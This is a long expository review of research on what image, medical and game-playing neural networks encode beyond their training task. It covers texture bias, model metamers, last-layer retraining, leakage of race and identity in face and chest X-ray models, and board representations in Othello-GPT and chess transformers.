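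Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which removed the original textures but left the shapes mostly intact. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It also included the right category in its top five predictions for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, although it had not trained on any. By the same measure, the network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted ones. The same design can thus rely on either shape or texture, depending largely on the training images.

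Networks also use backgrounds as a cue. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) tested VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, with objects in unlikely places, such as a hatchet in a supermarket. The accuracy of its first guess was 27% lower than for objects in likely places. In two earlier studies with the same scenes, people's accuracy fell by only 13% or 14%.

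Jacob and colleagues also looked for effects known from human vision by measuring how much the network's activity differed between pairs of images. One such effect is that people find an object more similar to its left-right mirror image than to its upside-down one. VGG-16 showed the same tendency after training but not before, although its task never required comparing mirror images. The trained network lacked several other effects, including those that depend on registering three-dimensional shape or on treating a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever hides it. Training on categories therefore gives a network some of the structure of human vision but leaves out some that a person would need to pick up an object or walk around it.

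Work on rats also suggests that networks rely on less stable cues than animals do. In *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) gave VGG-16 the same object-recognition tasks that rats had learned in earlier experiments, after blurring the images to match a rat's eyesight. They covered or altered parts of the objects to determine which features the rats and the network relied on. When an object changed in size, position or angle, the rats kept using the same features more consistently than the network did. This may be partly because rats use their eyes for much more than one laboratory task, but they also differ from VGG-16 in almost every other respect.

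### Pictures that a network treats as the same

Cue-conflict images test only the cues that researchers have thought of. Researchers can use metamers to find out what a network ignores without guessing in advance. In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same, such as two mixtures of colored light that both appear yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

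They ran a network on a photograph x and recorded the activity f(x) of one layer. Then they took an image of random noise, x′, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

while keeping the network's weights fixed. When this ratio is close to zero, the layer responds to the two images in almost the same way. So does every later layer, because later layers receive only what this one passes on. If the layer keeps everything that makes the photograph recognizable to people, they should be able to recognize the new image as well.

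People could mostly recognize the images made for early layers. For the last layers of ten networks trained to recognize objects, many of the images looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than chance. The networks classified these images as confidently as they classified the photographs. Networks trained to recognize spoken words gave similar results with sounds.

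These failures don't come only from training on categories. Feather and colleagues got similar results from self-supervised networks, which train without labels by learning to respond similarly to different crops of the same picture. Networks trained on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted images did no better, so reliance on texture doesn't explain the failures either. Adversarial training helped. Engineers alter each training image slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error, and train the network to classify it correctly anyway. People recognized metamers from these networks more often, but still much less reliably than photographs.

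A layer can encode an object's pose and position and also respond to noise as if it were a photograph. These findings are compatible because probes and metamers test a layer on different ranges of images. Researchers fit probes to ordinary pictures, and among those, the layer may register every change of pose. But a probe's only input is the layer's activity, so if it outputs "facing left" for a photograph of a dog, it will also output "facing left" for the noise that serves as the photograph's metamer. The layer tracks pose through patterns that accompany it in photographs but can also occur without any dog. Training on photographs does not require a network to distinguish these cases.

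Metamers therefore reveal a kind of narrowness that is absent from the three-property world, where the narrow code loses only distinctions that don't matter to the task. A recognition network that responds to noise as it would to a dog has lost a distinction that does matter for recognizing dogs. This loss doesn't hurt the network's performance in training, but only because the training images never included such noise.

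Much of this loss is specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that the metamers people could recognize were generally the ones other networks could recognize too. If every network had ignored the same things because they were irrelevant to the task, other networks would have recognized all the metamers easily. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) adjusted each image to match several networks at once, which made the images easier for people to recognize. The approach worked less well for vision transformers. Even when adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, people often couldn't tell what the images showed.

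Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, changed a photograph step by step along directions that a network responds to, until participants could tell the altered version from the original. People were less sensitive to changes in the features of the network's early layers than to changes in those of its late layers. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing, whereas Feather and colleagues found the greatest mismatch in late layers. Feather and colleagues, however, looked for differences that people see and the network does not respond to, while Kamao and colleagues looked for the reverse. An early layer that keeps nearly every detail of the pixels would do well on the first test and badly on the second. Kamao and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network, whose late layers were already closer to human vision than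 most.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on texture or background may still encode the properties it doesn't use. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) using Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto landscape photographs. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone.

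Researchers score such networks by worst-group accuracy, which here is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they showed the same network birds on a plain gray background, its worst-group accuracy was 94%, nearly as high as that of a network trained on birds without any landscape. The network could recognize the birds, but the landscapes had been overriding that information in its predictions.

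The last layer of such a network adds up weighted features. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image is roughly the score it would give the bird alone plus the score it would give the background alone. If a duck contributes 2 points toward "waterbird" and a forest contributes 3 points toward "landbird", the network will classify a duck in a forest as a landbird, even though it has detected the duck correctly. Giving the background features less weight would correct the mistake without changing the earlier layers.

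The researchers' method, deep feature reweighting, does this by throwing away the last layer, keeping the rest of the network as it is, and training a new last layer on a small set of images in which every combination is equally common. On the standard version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. On a task of recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where very few of the blond people were men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The method did as well as the best existing ones, most of which retrain the whole network. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on both tasks, because the old shortcut had been right most of the time.

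This is good evidence that the networks encoded the neglected property in a form that a weighted sum could use. However, the networks for both tasks had first been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds and people, so they may have learned the features there and retained them during the later training.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to tell apart, such as a coat or a dress. Both halves predicted the right answer. Researchers had already shown that networks in this situation tend to rely entirely on the easier half, which is called extreme simplicity bias. When the two halves always agreed during training, the networks got every image wrong in at least one of the groups where the halves disagreed. A linear probe could still tell the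 coats from the dresses with high accuracy.

In the hardest case, where the bottom half showed a car or a truck and the top half always predicted the answer, the probe could no longer reliably tell cars from trucks. When the halves disagreed in 1% of the training images, it could do so almost as well as a network trained on cars and trucks alone. So a network may never learn a difficult property if an easy one always gives the right answer, but a few exceptions in the training data are enough for it to do so.

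These results are about properties that predict the right answer. Training a network to classify coats and dresses can favor learning about sleeves, even if a digit in the other half of the image makes them unnecessary, but it doesn't favor learning the coat's color. Last-layer retraining therefore shows that networks often learn more than one feature that predicts the same answer, which is a more limited kind of breadth than Xie and colleagues found.

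The method had less effect on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on the repainted images, which raised its preference for shape in cue-conflict tests from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained on repainted images from the start reaches 81.4%. The last layer evidently had access to some information about shape, but not enough to replace texture.

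The cue-conflict test can also fail to detect what a network has learned about shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary and repainted images, then fine-tuned it on ordinary ones. It learned to locate objects in photographs better than a standard network did, scoring 75.1 against 70.7 on a common benchmark, which suggests that it had learned more about shape. But when Kirichenko and colleagues gave it the cue-conflict test, it classified images by shape only 20.5% of the time, slightly less often than the standard network. Whatever it had learned about shape helped it locate objects but had almost no influence on how it classified images whose shape and texture conflicted.

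Retraining the last layer is also less dependable outside the standard benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied it to realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group, but the retrained networks remain susceptible to shortcuts. The method also requires a set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer, and engineers usually have to know what the shortcut is to assemble one. The shortcut is much harder to identify in a hospital's archive of scans than in a benchmark that engineers made by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

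## Personal attributes found in face and medical models

Many image networks process pictures of people, so they may encode a person's race, age or identity even when they were trained to predict something else. If a diagnostic network also uses race to reach its answers, it may give some patients worse diagnoses.

### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, introduced the term *overlearning* for when a network trained on a simple task also learns to recognize sensitive attributes that aren't part of the task. They trained networks on seven datasets of images, text and health records. For each network, they trained a second, small network to infer an attribute from the activity of the first one's last hidden layer. Knowing the right answer to the training task would have revealed little about the attribute. The correlation between the two was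 at most 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the six datasets where they measured it.

| Training task | Attribute inferred | Accuracy on the training task | Accuracy on the attribute | Guessing the most common attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face (UTKFace) | Race | 90.4% | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Gender from a face (FaceScrub) | Which of 500 people it is | 98.8% | 33.7% | 1.4% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 91.4% | 31.0% | 1.4% |
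| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 76.2% | 38.5% | 6.9% |
| Score given in a review | Which of 137 authors | 57.8% | 33.1% | 15.9% |
| Mortality score above zero, from health records | Which of nine age ranges | 84.3% | 32.5% | 16.0% |
| Identity from a picture of a head | Whether two heads come from one photo | 77.3% | 88.0% | 68.5% |

Because the only baseline is guessing, the table shows that the networks encoded the attributes, but not that training put them there.

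Another experiment suggests that the gender classifiers learned little that was specific to race. Song and Shmatikov trained classifiers on faces of only one race, then used a second network, trained with race labels, to infer race from the classifiers' activity on faces of four races. Accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, almost the same as for the classifier trained on all races. They concluded that a network can learn to recognize races it has never seen. A simpler explanation is that features that help determine gender also differ somewhat between races, and that the second network learned to combine them. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with rendered objects, by contrast, networks encoded a non-target property better if it had varied during training.

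Song and Shmatikov suggest that some tasks may require low-level features that also serve other tasks. Using CKA, they found that the early layers of a gender classifier and a race classifier were very similar, and that this similarity appeared very early in training.

They also tested whether the features carried over to new tasks. They kept a network's convolutional layers, replaced the later ones, and fine-tuned the result to predict the sensitive attribute, using 2% to 10% as much data as in the original training. The fine-tuned networks identified people in FaceScrub 7 to 15 percentage points more accurately than networks trained from scratch on the same small datasets. The advantage was 7 to 13 points for identifying who wrote a tweet, but less than 5 points for race. On health records, fine-tuning made almost no difference and sometimes slightly reduced accuracy. The gains on faces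 show that training on gender helps a network learn to recognize people, though training on some other property of faces might have helped just as much.

### Attempts to remove an attribute

Engineers can try to *censor* an attribute, which means training a network so that its activity doesn't reveal it. One method trains the network against an opponent that tries to infer the attribute from the activity. The network adjusts its weights to minimize

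error on the task − γ × opponent's error on the attribute

where γ sets the importance of defeating the opponent. When Song and Shmatikov applied this to the UTKFace gender classifier, the accuracy of inferring race fell from 62.2% to 53.3%, and the classifier was almost as good at its task as before. But an attacker can recover some of the lost information by training an uncensored network and learning to translate the censored activity into that network's activity. This raised the accuracy for race to 59.4%.

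Another method penalizes the network for keeping any information about its input beyond what the task needs. It usually removed more of the attribute but also reduced task accuracy more. Song and Shmatikov concluded that overlearning is unavoidable for some tasks. The method worked better on scenes, where it reduced accuracy at inferring the kind of scene from 31.0% to 2.3%, and translation recovered only 3.1%. Accuracy on the task itself, distinguishing indoor from outdoor scenes, fell by only 1.6 points. A nearly narrow representation was therefore possible for that task, at least in the last hidden layer.

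In FaceScrub classifiers censored only at the last hidden layer, attackers could still repurpose earlier layers to identify people. Censoring the first layer at a moderate strength prevented this for every layer and lowered accuracy on gender by 4.5 points. At a higher strength, accuracy fell by 45 points, to no better than chance.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, prove that some leakage is unavoidable whenever labels are uncertain, as when two people might disagree about whether a face is smiling. If a network's activity raises the accuracy of guessing the label from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, then an observer can guess some attribute more accurately from the activity and the label together than from the label alone, by at least the same factor. In the three-property world, each object's distance is certain, so the theorem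 doesn't apply, and the narrow code reveals nothing beyond distance.

The theorem doesn't imply that the leaked attribute will be race or anything else people want to keep private. If an annotator mislabels a smiling face as "not smiling", the activity may still reveal that the face looks like a smiling one, which is enough to count as leakage. The experiments are more worrying. Stadler and colleagues trained classifiers on about a dozen attributes of faces and found that, for every task, the activity revealed a lot about at least one other attribute. For instance, the activity of a smile classifier helped an attacker guess whether the person was White. When the researchers censored the attribute that leaked most, another one leaked instead.

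### Race in medical images

A medical image may contain information about race that a network trained to detect disease doesn't encode. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether images contain this information by training networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random patient from the group in question higher than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals they hadn't trained on, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally can't identify race from these images.

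Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out which features the networks used to predict race from X-rays, but did not identify them. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses alone with at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. The networks still did better than chance on X-rays shrunk to four by four pixels, and did well on X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell what the images showed.

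The result may not hold for every kind of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of ultrasound videos of the heart, found that networks could predict age and sex accurately but race much less so. The race predictions didn't transfer well between institutions, and they seemed to depend on other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

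### Do disease detectors encode race?

Networks trained to report race can't show what disease detectors learn. In a preprint of the same study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the researchers trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze all its layers except the last, and trained a new last layer to report race. The resulting network reached AUCs between 0.80 and 0.86 at reporting race. The researchers concluded that disease detectors are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

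Glocker, Jones and colleagues repeated the test with controls in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They trained the same network design in four ways before freezing it.

| Training of the frozen layers | AUC for White patients | AUC for Asian patients | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
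| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained on everyday photographs, and no X-rays, predicted race as well as the disease detector did. So did a disease detector trained only on White patients. The disease detector's advantage over the untrained network therefore doesn't show that it learned about race by learning to detect disease. A network trained on race, sex and disease together scored about 0.17 higher on race, so the disease detector's features were far from the best ones for predicting race.

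A probe can easily read an attribute from generic features even if the network learned nothing specific to that attribute. Suppose a network represents two features of an image, x₁ and x₂. Disease depends on x₁ + x₂ and race on x₁ − x₂, and the sum and difference are unrelated. The network needs both features to detect disease, so a probe can also read race from them, even though the network's last layer only adds them. Glocker and colleagues therefore consider a successful probe necessary, but not sufficient, for showing that a network uses an attribute.

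An untrained network is a good enough control for whether training of any kind made race easier to read. But race was no easier to read from the disease detector than from a network trained on unrelated pictures, so the comparison doesn't show that disease training in particular helped. The disease detector also did no better than one trained on patients of a single race, which doesn't show that exposure to different races mattered. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier did only slightly better than versions trained on a single race, and they didn't compare it with a network trained on pictures of something else.

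### Do they use it?

Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the disease detector used race or sex. They plotted the directions in which its activity varied most. Healthy and sick patients separated clearly along the main direction, and younger patients tended to group with the healthy ones, but the plots showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. Statistical tests did show some differences between racial groups in the detector's outputs.

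Glocker and colleagues also checked whether the detector made different errors for different groups. It wrongly reported "no finding" more often for Black patients, but this difference disappeared on one dataset and shrank on the other when they resampled the test patients so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. Even then, the detector missed more cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the detector used race, though they acknowledge that their methods could miss weak effects. They also didn't alter the information about race inside the network, which would have been a more direct test.

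Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared many disease detectors trained with different settings. For each detector, they measured how well a probe could predict an attribute from the frozen features and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. The correlation between the two measures was 0.82 for age in detectors of "no finding", 0.71 for race in detectors of effusion and 0.59 for sex in detectors of collapsed lungs. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* also treats such a correlation as a test for shortcuts.

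This is better evidence that the network uses the encoding than a successful probe is, because it connects the encoding to the network's errors. But other explanations remain possible. Lung and heart disease are more common in older patients, so a setting that made a network rely more on signs of aging might both make age easier to read from the network and produce different errors for young and old patients.

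Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the differences in error rates. Adversarial training against the encoding of an attribute made the rates more equal, with little loss of overall performance. But a method that gives more weight to the groups a network does worst on had a similar effect without targeting the encoding, so the success of adversarial training doesn't prove that the encoding caused the differences. At hospitals that hadn't supplied training data, the networks with the most equal error rates in training often weren't the fairest. Choosing the network that encoded the least about the attribute gave fairer results on average.

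### Current medical models

Engineers now often start with a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, then freeze it and train a small classifier on its features. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested six such models on 230,697 chest X-rays. They removed the part of the features that a linear model could predict from a patient attribute, retrained the classifiers and measured how much worse they became at detecting ten findings.

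| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average loss of AUC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The strength of an attribute's association with a finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in the damage caused by removing that attribute. It predicted the damage much better than how easily the attribute could be read, and the easiest attributes to read were often not the most damaging to remove. The results were similar for all six models, including several trained only on everyday images.

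These results show that the classifiers could detect disease about as well without linear information about sex or race. They don't show that the original classifiers didn't use that information, because retraining allows a classifier to replace one cue with another. The removal was also incomplete, since a non-linear probe could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) likewise found that non-linear probes could predict race from some models where linear probes failed.

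In Kim and colleagues' study, removing race hardly changed the differences in performance between racial groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such differences arise because classifiers usually apply the same score threshold to everyone when reporting a disease. If one group's scores are all slightly higher, the classifier ranks patients within that group just as well, but more of the group's healthy patients pass the threshold.

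Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public models. No classifier ranked patients significantly less accurately in one racial group than in another at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. At one hospital, however, false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of the classifiers, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other, they differed significantly for 54, with a median difference of 6. Kim and colleagues reported a gap in ranking accuracy, but they compared the best-performing group with the worst, which would differ by chance alone. The groups' average scores were nearly equal.

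Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained classifiers on the features of an untrained network. Unequal error rates are therefore not evidence that a medical model has learned to represent race. They also do not show that race is irrelevant to the classifier, since even random features carry some information about race.

There is better evidence that classifiers use age. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased linear information about sex, race and age from the features of three current models and trained new classifiers on what remained. The share of sick patients classified as healthy varied less between age groups with the new classifiers than with the original ones. The new classifiers differed from the originals only in lacking this information, so the originals probably relied on it or on something closely tied to it.

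Erasing the information didn't make it harder to work out whose X-rays had been in the classifiers' training data, which is another threat to patients' privacy. That risk depended much more on the classifier's size. On one model's features, an attack to identify the training patients reached an AUC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a small neural network, although the two classifiers detected disease about equally well.

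## Reading the hidden state of game players and navigators

Board games and simulated houses are easier to study than medical images because a computer can record their exact state at every step. Researchers have used them to study networks that learn to predict the next move in written records of games, and agents that learn to act from rewards. Neither kind of system is trained to report the board's state or the house's layout.

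### A board read from lists of moves

Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. To make a legal move, a player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The player then turns over the discs in between.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network learned to predict the next square. It never saw a board or the rules. The names of the squares were arbitrary symbols to it, and nothing indicated that C4 is next to B4.

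After training, the network's top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had just memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another one on data that excluded one of the four possible first moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. This second network's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time on games it couldn't have seen.

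They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. They did the same for a network trained on about 112,000 games between expert players. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

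The more powerful probe did hardly any better than the linear one on the untrained network, so it was reading a representation of the board that the network had formed during training, rather than computing the board from the moves itself.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activity x until the probe read the disc as black:

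x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers wanted, and α is the size of each adjustment. They started partway through the network and repeated the edit at every later layer, because the later layers otherwise partly restored the original disc. For an edited board with eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

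The edits were necessary because a network can contain a readable record that it barely uses. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) found that worked examples made general language models rely more on their internal map of a hidden grid, although the map was just as easy to read without them.

### Mine and yours

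Because the linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. They relabeled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the color of the player about to move. With these labels, the linear probes' accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

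Players take turns, so a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. To identify it as black, a probe has to combine whether it is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is. No weighted sum can do this, for the same reason that none can recover color from distance and the "matching" bit in the three-property world. On average, slightly more than half the squares are empty. A probe that recognized the empty squares and guessed the color of every disc would score about 76%, which is roughly what the linear probes achieved.

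*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that to work out the legal moves, a network only needs to know which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent. If it used *black* and *white*, the labels a person would think of first, it would need one set of rules for black's moves and another for white's. When the discs were labeled relative to the player to move, a linear probe could read the board even from a network with a single layer.

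Nanda and colleagues also used simpler edits, adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activity at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

The finding doesn't depend on one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. All seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and the board features they learned were very similar. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence that such networks learn a model of the board. The models were all trained on the same task, though, so this similarity doesn't show that any of them learned more than the task required.

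### One mechanism or many local rules

A transformer can't update the board after each move, as a person following a game from a list of moves would, because information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. By the time the network has worked out the board after move 20, the result is several layers up, and the lower layers can't use it when they process move 21. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take about as many layers as a game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves.

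In 2024, researchers proposed that the network instead relies on a large collection of rules, each covering a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one unit that follows such a rule. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule applies only to that part of the board, and it is approximate because it doesn't check whether the line ends in a disc that makes the capture possible.

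To find out how common these units are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each unit's activity from the board with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is E2 empty?" Trees at most four questions deep accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units in one late layer. Removing the units that the trees predicted well sharply reduced the network's accuracy, but replacing their activity with the trees' predictions reduced it only slightly.

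In a finer test, Singh and colleagues took each square where a player can move and chose two different lines of discs, either of which could make the move legal. They then switched off the units whose rules matched the first line. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when only the first line made it legal and 0.031 when only the second did, so the units do promote the moves that their rules describe. But even when the first line was the only one of the two on the board, the probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in only 5.8% of cases. They infer that the network has other ways of predicting the move. They also cite research on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which don't follow rules of this kind.

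These results count against Othello-GPT having a world model if that means a single compact mechanism that applies the rules of Othello everywhere. They are compatible with a state model, because the network could use local rules to work out the board and then derive the legal moves from it. Nanda's edits to the network's internal board still change the predicted moves, however the network arrived at that board. The local rules are also compatible with the network's success on impossible boards, because a rule that checks three squares works just as well when the arrangement of the other 61 could never have occurred in a real game.

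Kumar and colleagues would presumably call such a network fractured, because it has separate rules for different parts of the board when one general rule would be enough. But it still represents every square, so it isn't narrow.

### Two sets of rules in one network

Chawla and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of standard Othello and a variant. In one variant, a capture turns over only the two outermost discs in a captured line. The same sequence of moves can then be legal in both games but lead to different boards, so a network given only those moves has to allow for both.

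The networks mostly used the same representation for both games. Researchers could edit a network's representation of the board in a variant game almost as well with a probe fitted to standard games as with one fitted to the variant. The same was true of a second variant with very different rules. In a third, the researchers kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares, and the network still learned the same kind of board. The probes' directions for the two versions seemed unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. A single rotation in each layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions matched in the same way.

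For the variant that turns over only the outermost discs, the more often a square differed between that game's board and standard Othello's, the more the network's representations of the square differed. The network also estimated which game it was following, mainly in its fourth and fifth layers. Chawla and colleagues changed this estimate on move lists that were legal in both games, then measured the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in only one. Standard Othello's share of that probability was 0.48 before the change, 0.68 when they pushed the estimate toward standard Othello, and 0.01 when they pushed it toward the variant.

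The second variant, in which captured discs disappear and players can move next to any of their own discs, gave a different result. Almost all random games under these rules soon include a move that standard Othello forbids. Out of 20 million such games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to still be legal in both games at move 5, and at most one after move 12. On longer move sequences that were legal in both, a probe could read the standard board with 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. Pushing an early layer toward the variant raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%.

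So the network tracked a second board when doing so helped with the training games, and largely stopped when it almost never helped. Testing the probe only on ordinary games would not have revealed this, because both games' boards could be recovered accurately there. The experiments covered one network design and equal mixtures of two games, so other mixtures might produce a different balance.

### Is a full board more than the task needs?

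Othello-GPT needs information about nearly every square on the board to predict all the legal moves, even though its task seems narrow because it outputs a single square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on the arrangement of discs across the board and not on any simple feature of the previous move. The board is therefore more like the distance in the three-property world, which the network has to report, than the color, which it could ignore. An accurate representation of the board is impressive because the network had to infer it from symbols, but even a minimal representation would include most of the board.

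The end of the game partly tests this explanation. Most squares are full by then, and the few empty ones are increasingly likely to be legal moves, so a network might do well with cues such as whether an empty square has the player's own discs around it. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Probes also read the board less accurately late in the game. The network may rely less on the board because it no longer needs all of it, as one would expect of a narrow representation, or it may use simpler cues because the board has become too hard to work out. It still uses the board to some extent, since edits to it after move 30 had the expected effect, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them.

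The training games also affect how much of the board a network uses. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on expert games, because experts choose among legal moves for strategic reasons.

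Human games contain information about the players as well as the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers to predict the written records of 16 million games from the chess website Lichess, one character at a time. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe could identify what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network.

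Karvonen also deleted pieces from the network's internal board. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece. After the edit, 92% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% before. But removing one pawn also blurred the network's representation of the other pawns.

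The network's activity also varied with the players' skill. Chess players have an Elo rating, which rises when they win and falls when they lose. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%, so one can infer a good deal about skill from the moves alone, but training made skill much easier to read from the network's activity.

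Karvonen tested whether the network used this information by subtracting its average activity in 2,000 games between weak players from its average activity in 2,000 games between strong ones. Adding this difference to the network's activity, or subtracting it, changed how often the network beat a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish.

| Start of the game | Unchanged network | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
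|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The gain after random moves was plausibly large because a game that starts with nonsense looks like a game between bad players, and a network that predicts such players' next moves will play badly. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. When Karvonen subtracted skill, more than 98% of the network's moves were still legal, so damage to the network can't easily explain the losses.

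A network's representation of player skill is better evidence of breadth than its representation of the board, because skill doesn't affect which moves are legal and nobody trained the network to report it. But strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so estimating skill helps predict a person's next move. Even a perfectly narrow representation for this task would therefore include some information about skill. Predicting people's moves is a broader task than predicting random legal ones. Representing a property with no bearing on the next move would be stronger evidence of breadth.

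### Maps in agents that can't see

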